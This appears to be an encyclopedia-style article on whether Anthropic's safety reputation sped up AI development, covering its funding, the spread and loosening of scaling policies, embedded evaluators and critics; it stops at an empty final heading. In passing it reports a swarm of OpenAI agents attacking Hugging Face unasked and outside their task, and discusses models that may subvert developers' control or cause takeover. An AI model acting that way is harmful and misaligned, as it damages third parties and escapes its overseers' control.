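# Does a safety reputation speed up an AI lab by attracting talent, customers and capital?

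## How fear of AI helped found and fund three leading labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Three leading labs, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic, drew founders, money or staff from a small circle of people who feared that such models could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. People now associate Anthropic most with that fear. It has a safety reputation, meaning that staff, customers, investors or officials believe it takes AI risks more seriously than its rivals do.

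People who share the fear disagree about what a reputation for safety has done. Critics argue that it strengthens one more competitor at the frontier, so powerful AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would have. Defenders reply that a trusted and successful lab can raise standards across the industry, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. Other critics think the talk of danger is mainly marketing or lobbying.

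### From reputation to acceleration

The charge of acceleration rests on a chain of cause and effect:

1. A safety reputation brings a lab people, money, customers or political goodwill.
2. Without the reputation, some of those resources would not have gone into frontier work at all.
3. The lab uses them to advance capabilities, that is, what its models can do, as distinct from how safely they do it.
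4. Rivals notice the advance and speed up in response.

Most of the argument is about whether the resources would have gone to frontier work anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular person, investment or company, but the answer matters a great deal.

Suppose a lab with a reputation for safety hires 100 researchers. Without that lab, 70 of them would have joined a rival and 30 would have left the field. The lab's hiring therefore adds only 30 people to frontier AI work worldwide, and a critic who counts all 100 overstates the addition more than threefold.

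The other 70 can still matter, because a young lab may need exactly those people to catch up, while a rival with thousands of staff will hardly miss them. If the young lab does catch up, two strong labs compete where there was one, and each may rush because of the other. The split could instead slow progress, since two labs that keep secrets from each other duplicate much of their work. We can't tell which happened from headcounts alone without knowing how rivals behaved.

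The same reasoning applies to money. A dollar that replaces another investor's dollar doesn't increase total funding, though it may change who has a say in the lab and how soon the lab must show a profit.

### Three foundings

DeepMind began in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was an early investor and sat on its board. He described his strategy as an attempt to "displace money that doesn't care". According to Semafor's April 2023 profile, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn had been sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn of the danger.

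OpenAI followed in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, distrusted DeepMind under Google's ownership. OpenAI's mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker that counted advanced AI among the global catastrophic risks, wrote that it had disagreed with the lab's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important.

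Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former staff say the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and didn't trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some add that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize AI risk.

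OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded partly in response to concerns about an existing lab. Tallinn told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He welcomed a company focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", because a new competitor might speed up development.

### The early money

Tallinn's role at DeepMind was smaller than some retellings suggest. He took no part in the first funding round, where Peter Thiel was the major investor. His fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn did have a board seat, and his stake may have helped get his views heard, but a stake that small can't have decided whether DeepMind survived.

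The grant to OpenAI is the best documented of the early payments. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million, paid as $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists the grant with the same figures. The money was for general support and was not restricted to safety research. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art.

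Open Philanthropy wanted influence. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years or so, an organization at the frontier would probably shape events far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. A seat inside such an organization was therefore valuable even if the chance of success was low. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the partnership would make safety work more respectable and give safety-minded researchers better careers. It disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

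Karnofsky has since conceded in an interview that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, all else being equal. But he argued that without OpenAI, some other company would probably have done similar things and cared less about the risks. In a later debate among effective altruists, one participant guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and that the $30 million grant had added very little. The participant also doubted that the grant was why most of them worked there. The guess is not based on any measurement, but it shifts the question from whether the money sped up OpenAI to whether the endorsement helped it recruit.

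Anthropic announced its first round, a Series A of $124 million, on May 28, 2021. Tallinn led the round, and Anthropic (2021) named Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and James McClave among the other investors. Accounts differ on who approached whom. Dario Amodei turned to Tallinn, among others, in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), but Semafor reported that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Tallinn did not take a board seat and instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, to represent his worries.

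In 2022 Anthropic, by then about 40 people, raised a much larger second round, a $580 million Series B. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a prominent funder of effective altruist causes, led the round. Anthropic also listed two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as participants, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn says FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares, which would be about 86% of the round. Some reports date the purchase to 2021, and some count Bankman-Fried among the founding investors, but neither claim matches Anthropic's announcements.

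FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its stake in Anthropic passed to the creditors' estate. Coinspeaker's *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* reported in March 2024 that the estate had sold about two-thirds of the stake. According to BTW Media, the whole stake was 8% of Anthropic, and the largest buyer was a company aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates. Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. The sale brought Anthropic no new cash, but it shows that two years after the Series B, investors with no special interest in AI risk were willing to pay a price that valued the company at around $16.6 billion.

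### Would the money have come anyway?

Critics inside the safety movement see the same pattern in all three labs. Founders voice concern about dangerous AI, which helps them recruit worried engineers and raise their first funds. The lab then needs far more computing power than its first backers can pay for, turns to a large technology company, and ends up competing on capabilities like other labs. On this view, the early investors supplied both start-up capital and a seal of approval, and the approval was harder to replace. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

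Tallinn has answered this criticism in writing. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded other companies that split off from OpenAI, perhaps on better terms for the founders. He thinks the founders came to him because they did not want venture capital's profit motive to weigh heavily on their first strategy. He concedes that pointing to "aligned" investors, people known to share the worry about AI, may have helped with early recruiting, though he finds the effect unclear.

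Tallinn also accepts a second criticism as fair. An investor may be right that someone else would replace a single investment, but the investments add up if everyone who shares the worry reasons that way. He links this to functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if setting the policy for everyone who decides in the same way. Dai, who doubts that human decisions are similar enough for the theory to apply, does not rely on it. Tallinn responds that his own policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His giving rises with his wealth, and he thinks the world needs it most if AI moves fast. That is a reasonable hedge, but it doesn't show that the investment itself left the pace of AI unchanged.

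Tallinn has an obvious stake in the answer, and his reply can't be tested, but it is fairly strong for the Series A. The founders had led the work on GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, and venture capitalists could have provided $124 million. Schmidt's investment in the round suggests that the company also appealed to people outside the safety movement.

The reply is weaker for the FTX money, which it does not directly address. It is much harder to imagine an ordinary fund putting half a billion dollars into a company of 40 people months before ChatGPT made such companies fashionable. Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by early 2023, and at face value the dates suggest that FTX brought a large sum forward by a year or less. But Google's investment is not clean evidence of what would have happened without FTX, because Anthropic had already had FTX's money to build with.

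If Tallinn is right that other investors were ready to invest, his money added little to the total, and the case for investing depends on what it changed inside the lab. In 2023 he called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to address safety concerns. But his overall verdict was bleak. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded declined to sign an open letter that asked for a six-month pause.

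### The share offering of November 2026

Anthropic's next backers invested far more. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each for its initial public offering, a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Roughly $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, who were selling about 24 million of the shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the offering was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's in June, which raised about $75 billion.

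Some sources give higher totals because the sale had other parts. The banks that ran it used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion. Seven companies bought a further $26.0 billion of stock privately. Anthropic (2026) gave the combined figure as $119.5 billion before costs. The company expected to keep about $117 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

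Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. At the IPO price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios. Its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading and had slipped back towards $1 trillion by November 28, Nolan reported.

The Series A and Series B together come to $704 million, less than 1% of $81.3 billion. The 2026 buyers had other motives. The private sale went to two cloud companies, Microsoft and Google, and five chip firms: AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. All but Micron and TSMC were already supplying Anthropic, some through partners. After the sale, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. Zinner notes that Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure,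 which gives its large suppliers a commercial reason to keep it growing.

A lab does not seem to need a safety reputation to raise such sums either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders on safety, yet OpenAI was aiming at a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes as a reduced target. If the reputation still brings Anthropic capital, it probably does so indirectly, through customers whose spending makes the shares attractive.

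The early money could still explain why there was a company to float at all, and when it got going. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, around the time it announced the Series B, so the earlier round, which Tallinn led, probably paid for much of that work. Anthropic therefore already had a model and a team when ChatGPT set off a rush of investment at the end of the year. If its founders had spent 2021 looking for other backers, they might have started some months later, or started on time with investors who wanted a product sooner. A later start could have slowed the pace of AI, while pressure for a product could have quickened it, and the funding record doesn't show which was more likely. A lasting effect is more likely to have come through recruiting. When a lab has a few dozen staff, a handful of people who join because they trust its backers can change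 what it is able to build.

The influence that the early backers hoped to buy has weakened. Tallinn told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in 2026 that each stakeholder in Anthropic has less and less say as the company grows, and that he had no direct part in its decision that year to hold back its most capable model. He also estimated that about $1 trillion a year is spent on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on AI safety.

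Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down (statement reproduced in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, by then on its way to being worth billions, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from its sale.

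## The case that a trusted lab raises industry standards

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that a leading lab speeds up the field. But he argues that being in the lead also lets Anthropic change how its rivals behave, and that this benefit outweighs the harm from the extra speed.

### Amodei's argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) assumes that other people will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. He wrote that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also thinks that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something that AI companies compete on.

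He described the mechanism more fully that November. In his account, rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented staff and so push other employers to match those practices, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that works this way could make AI less dangerous overall than if the company had never existed. This claim is as hard to check as the critics' claim that Anthropic has made powerful AI arrive sooner.

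Amodei's most concrete evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He names no company or practice, so outsiders can't test this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes this dynamic but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever they think the company wants to hear. Rivals may then misjudge what recruits care about.

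Commercial success matters to the argument because a leading company has more influence on its rivals. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a lab that is not in front. Mowshowitz takes the footnote as a reason not to race for first place. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so rivals who follow its example copy both its speed and its inadequate safeguards.

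Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months. Besides the safety concerns that Tallinn mentioned, Anthropic didn't want to "kick off a race". OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then started one. The delay is decent evidence that Amodei means what he says, but weak evidence for the race to the top, because his main rival didn't hold back too.

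### How the RSP spread

Anthropic's defenders most often cite the example of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. The policy ties safeguards to how dangerous Anthropic's models could be, with a structure borrowed from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. At AI Safety Level 2, a model's risks are comparable to those of other technologies. A Level 3 model could, for example, let an unskilled person do weapons-related work that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology, so Anthropic would need stronger security and stricter limits on what the model will answer.

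The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic meant other companies to copy the approach, and it still describes good risk governance as "exportable".

Amodei said at the Council that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, but the dates only partly support this.

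| Date | Step | What held companies to it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP | Its own promise |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework | Its own promise |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Its own promise |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul | A voluntary pledge to governments |
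| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework | Its own promise and the Seoul pledge |
| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Law |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Law |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Law |

After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI took three months to publish a similar policy, Google DeepMind eight and Meta almost seventeen. It is unclear how much of this Anthropic caused, because the idea was not Anthropic's alone. The company thanked ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests frontier models and is now called METR, for its help with the policy. A week after the RSP came out, ARC Evals published its own case for such policies and urged other developers to adopt them.

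Companies were also under pressure from governments. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. OpenAI answered that it was already working on what it called a risk-informed development policy. Google DeepMind later said that its framework drew on a broader conversation about "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term for this kind of policy. Although a company would be unlikely to say publicly that it was copying a competitor, neither described itself as following Anthropic.

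The Seoul summit offers the best evidence for separating the influence of Anthropic's example from that of the summit commitments. Companies that signed the commitments promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta published its framework a week before that summit opened. The deadline explains Meta's timing far better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic probably did provide the template, though. Officials can more easily ask for a framework when one company has already written one, and a rival can't easily call the request unworkable.

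The copied rules had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and that July OpenAI applied its own stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent. The rules made both companies add safeguards, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, and both still released their models.

Laws have extended the template to companies that might never have adopted it voluntarily. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is the strongest evidence for the race to the top, because a developer covered by SB 53 must publish a framework and can be fined for breaking it. But the developer writes the framework itself and may revise it as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons. The changelog of Anthropic's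 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026.

### How the promises loosened

The first of those versions, from February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now says it will delay development and deployment "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Under this policy, a lab that expects a rival to overtake it could go ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back.

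Anthropic (2026) said the revision drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz summarized Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge, which was that blindly keeping it amid so much competition would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board as part of Open Philanthropy's grant, also argued for the change. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and he now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

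The reasoning follows from Amodei's premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. If only the most careful lab stops, it loses its influence over the labs that continue. But the race to the top was supposed to make those labs more careful. Anthropic loosened its promise to stop because it could not count on rivals to do the same, which suggests that rivals had followed its example in publishing frameworks and adding safeguards, but not in making the most demanding commitment.

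OpenAI had already made an exception for competition in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the danger of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Outsiders will find Anthropic's exception much harder to judge than OpenAI's, because it depends on Anthropic's own view of its lead rather than on a rival's release, which outsiders can usually see.

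Anthropic wrote rivals' conduct into its safety framework before OpenAI did. Its October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. With OpenAI, that made three leading labs that added provisions of this kind within about seven months. They may have copied one another or responded separately to the same competitive pressure, but in either case the race to the top did not prevent these provisions.

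Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, blames AI companies for the pressure they now cite. He told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. In his view, all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and Anthropic is the most striking case because it talked the most about safety. His complaint about regulation applies less to Anthropic than to the industry as a whole, since Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws when no federal law existed to replace them. But his broader point holds, because Anthropic gave up its pledge before any law required rivals to make the same sacrifice.

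In place of the pledge, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes recommendations for the whole industry and separately provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to these provisions only if they can see enough to judge whether it follows them.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he said that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones with less and less human work. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents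 to do this, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers ahead. He wrote that current models offer plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

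He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. Amodei said the second needed the whole industry, and also help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Even then, he argued, American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

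Rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m., an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman had also said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

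Amodei had not changed all those minds in nine hours, although this looks like the race to the top working very quickly. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that OpenAI had published a long statement days before the essay appeared, backing mandatory national safety requirements and accepting that development might have to slow. Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body earlier in the year. Politicians were also demanding action, and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

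Others would not join. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each lab should make sure its own models were safe, and that companies already had the incentive to do so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most labs use, saw no need for new laws. Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said a handful of companies must not control it. Meta had also been slower than OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish a safety framework, so Anthropic's example seems to have the least influence on the companies that don't share its worries as much.

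### Evaluators inside the labs

The first step of Amodei's plan is the most recent test of whether other labs will imitate a trusted one. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them. Under METR's earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that the company had redacted nothing from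 the review.

The closer access soon led to a public disagreement. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models to be low. METR agreed, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider would have struggled to reach that conclusion without private data.

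In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to hand over the full version. White (2026), writing as the company's head of UK and Ireland, said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify. The worry about helping rivals is reasonable, but the redactions also protect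 Anthropic's valuable secrets, and readers have to take METR's word for much of the result.

OpenAI followed on November 16. Altman had promised "employee-like access" on the same day as Amodei, but the four agreements are narrower than that:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the limits of its work.
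- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also expects to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work.

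Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

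OpenAI's promise is the clearest case of one lab matching another, because Altman made it within hours of Anthropic's and in nearly the same words. Yet OpenAI has linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of what Altman said. OpenAI also had its own reason to act, since its agents had caused the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's example may have set the terms of Altman's promise, but it did not make OpenAI fulfil them in full.

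### Who enforces the standard?

Dave Karpf thinks this kind of shortfall is inevitable when companies police themselves. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that banks have those supervisors only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He argues that the evaluators will work beside people who earn several times as much, and that many will eventually apply for jobs at the lab.

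Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Some of the arrangements address evaluators' independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules may slow the movement of staff from evaluators to labs. But they don't give evaluators the power to stop a model, and Karpf is right that a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

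Amodei does not rely on voluntary action alone. In his September essay, he called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier labs. In his second essay, published at the end of November, he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Such a law would answer much of Karpf's objection about enforcement, though Karpf also distrusts rules that the industry has helped to write.

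The remaining dispute is over what Anthropic should do before such a law exists. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said refusing would show they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped for their own benefit. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his five principles on its own. But he has not promised that Anthropic will slow down alone by any fixed amount, and he still holds that a slowdown must cover the industry so that no lab has to sacrifice its commercial position.

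## Critics who see a faster race, marketing or lobbying

Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture is one of several against Anthropic, and the critics disagree about whether the danger from AI is real. Critics from the AI safety movement believe that AI could kill everyone, and that a trusted lab brings the danger closer. Some scholars of AI ethics think talk of extinction mostly advertises products that are weaker than their makers claim. Investors and advocates of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, suspect Anthropic of planning to burden smaller competitors with rules. If the danger is real, the charge of racing becomes more serious and the charge of advertising much weaker.

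### Critics who accept the danger

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that developers can't choose what goals a modern AI ends up with, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. They concluded that a superintelligent system made this way would probably kill everyone, whoever made it. On this view, a careful lab is barely safer than a careless one, and its safety reputation does harm by giving people who fear AI a respectable reason to build it.

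Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, judged the company by its leaders' beliefs rather than his own. Leaders of AI companies say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares was unsure whether that makes it right to build the technology, but he was confident that anyone who takes on the job must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

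He thinks Amodei fell short of this in September 2026, when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei first discussed which company a departing researcher had meant to criticize, then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", although *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

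Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In a thread about his decision, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. If he is right, the staff's trust in their own company gives them a reason to race.

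Two senior colleagues publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend). Samuel Marks, another research lead, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

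The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake, a narrower charge than many people sharing it may have realized. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he feared that it would have to, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping to justify the race. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe, but weaker evidence that the company has behaved worse than it says.

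Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and came to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) said that Anthropic had sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and by helping China through distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

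How much Anthropic contributed through each of these routes depends on what would have happened otherwise. A Chinese lab that could not distil Claude could have tried to distil one of OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's contribution there depends on how much better Claude was at the time. The pressure on OpenAI and Google matters more, because it is the last step from reputation to acceleration. Zarkesh is a better witness than most, because he spoke with many people at other labs after he left, but we can't learn from such conversations how much later those companies would have turned to recursive self-improvement without Anthropic.

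Zarkesh's most original concern is that Anthropic has a reason to stay suspicious of other labs just when they all need to trust one another enough to slow down together. Anthropic justifies being at the front partly by saying it can't trust others to lead, so the better it thinks of its rivals, the harder its own speed becomes to defend. That November, OpenAI decided to publish how well its base models predict text, a figure labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh saw this as a real gesture of good faith, though he allowed that OpenAI might also expect to gain from limits based on that measure.

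Zarkesh also gave Anthropic a good deal of credit, saying it had delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work without waiting for rivals. These are bigger sacrifices than publishing a framework, and they are evidence against the idea that competition now decides everything at the company.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, was harsher, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Their opinion may partly reflect Anthropic's position in the race, since people who expect the first superintelligence to be fatal will fear whichever lab is ahead, however careful it is. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, Coxon among them, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on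 recursive self-improvement.

Some critics accept much of the defenders' evidence. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, but calls the company's strategy deeply flawed. As CA23 understands it, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to last less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have accelerated the field to get a pause too short to be of much use.

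### Did Anthropic say it would not push the frontier?

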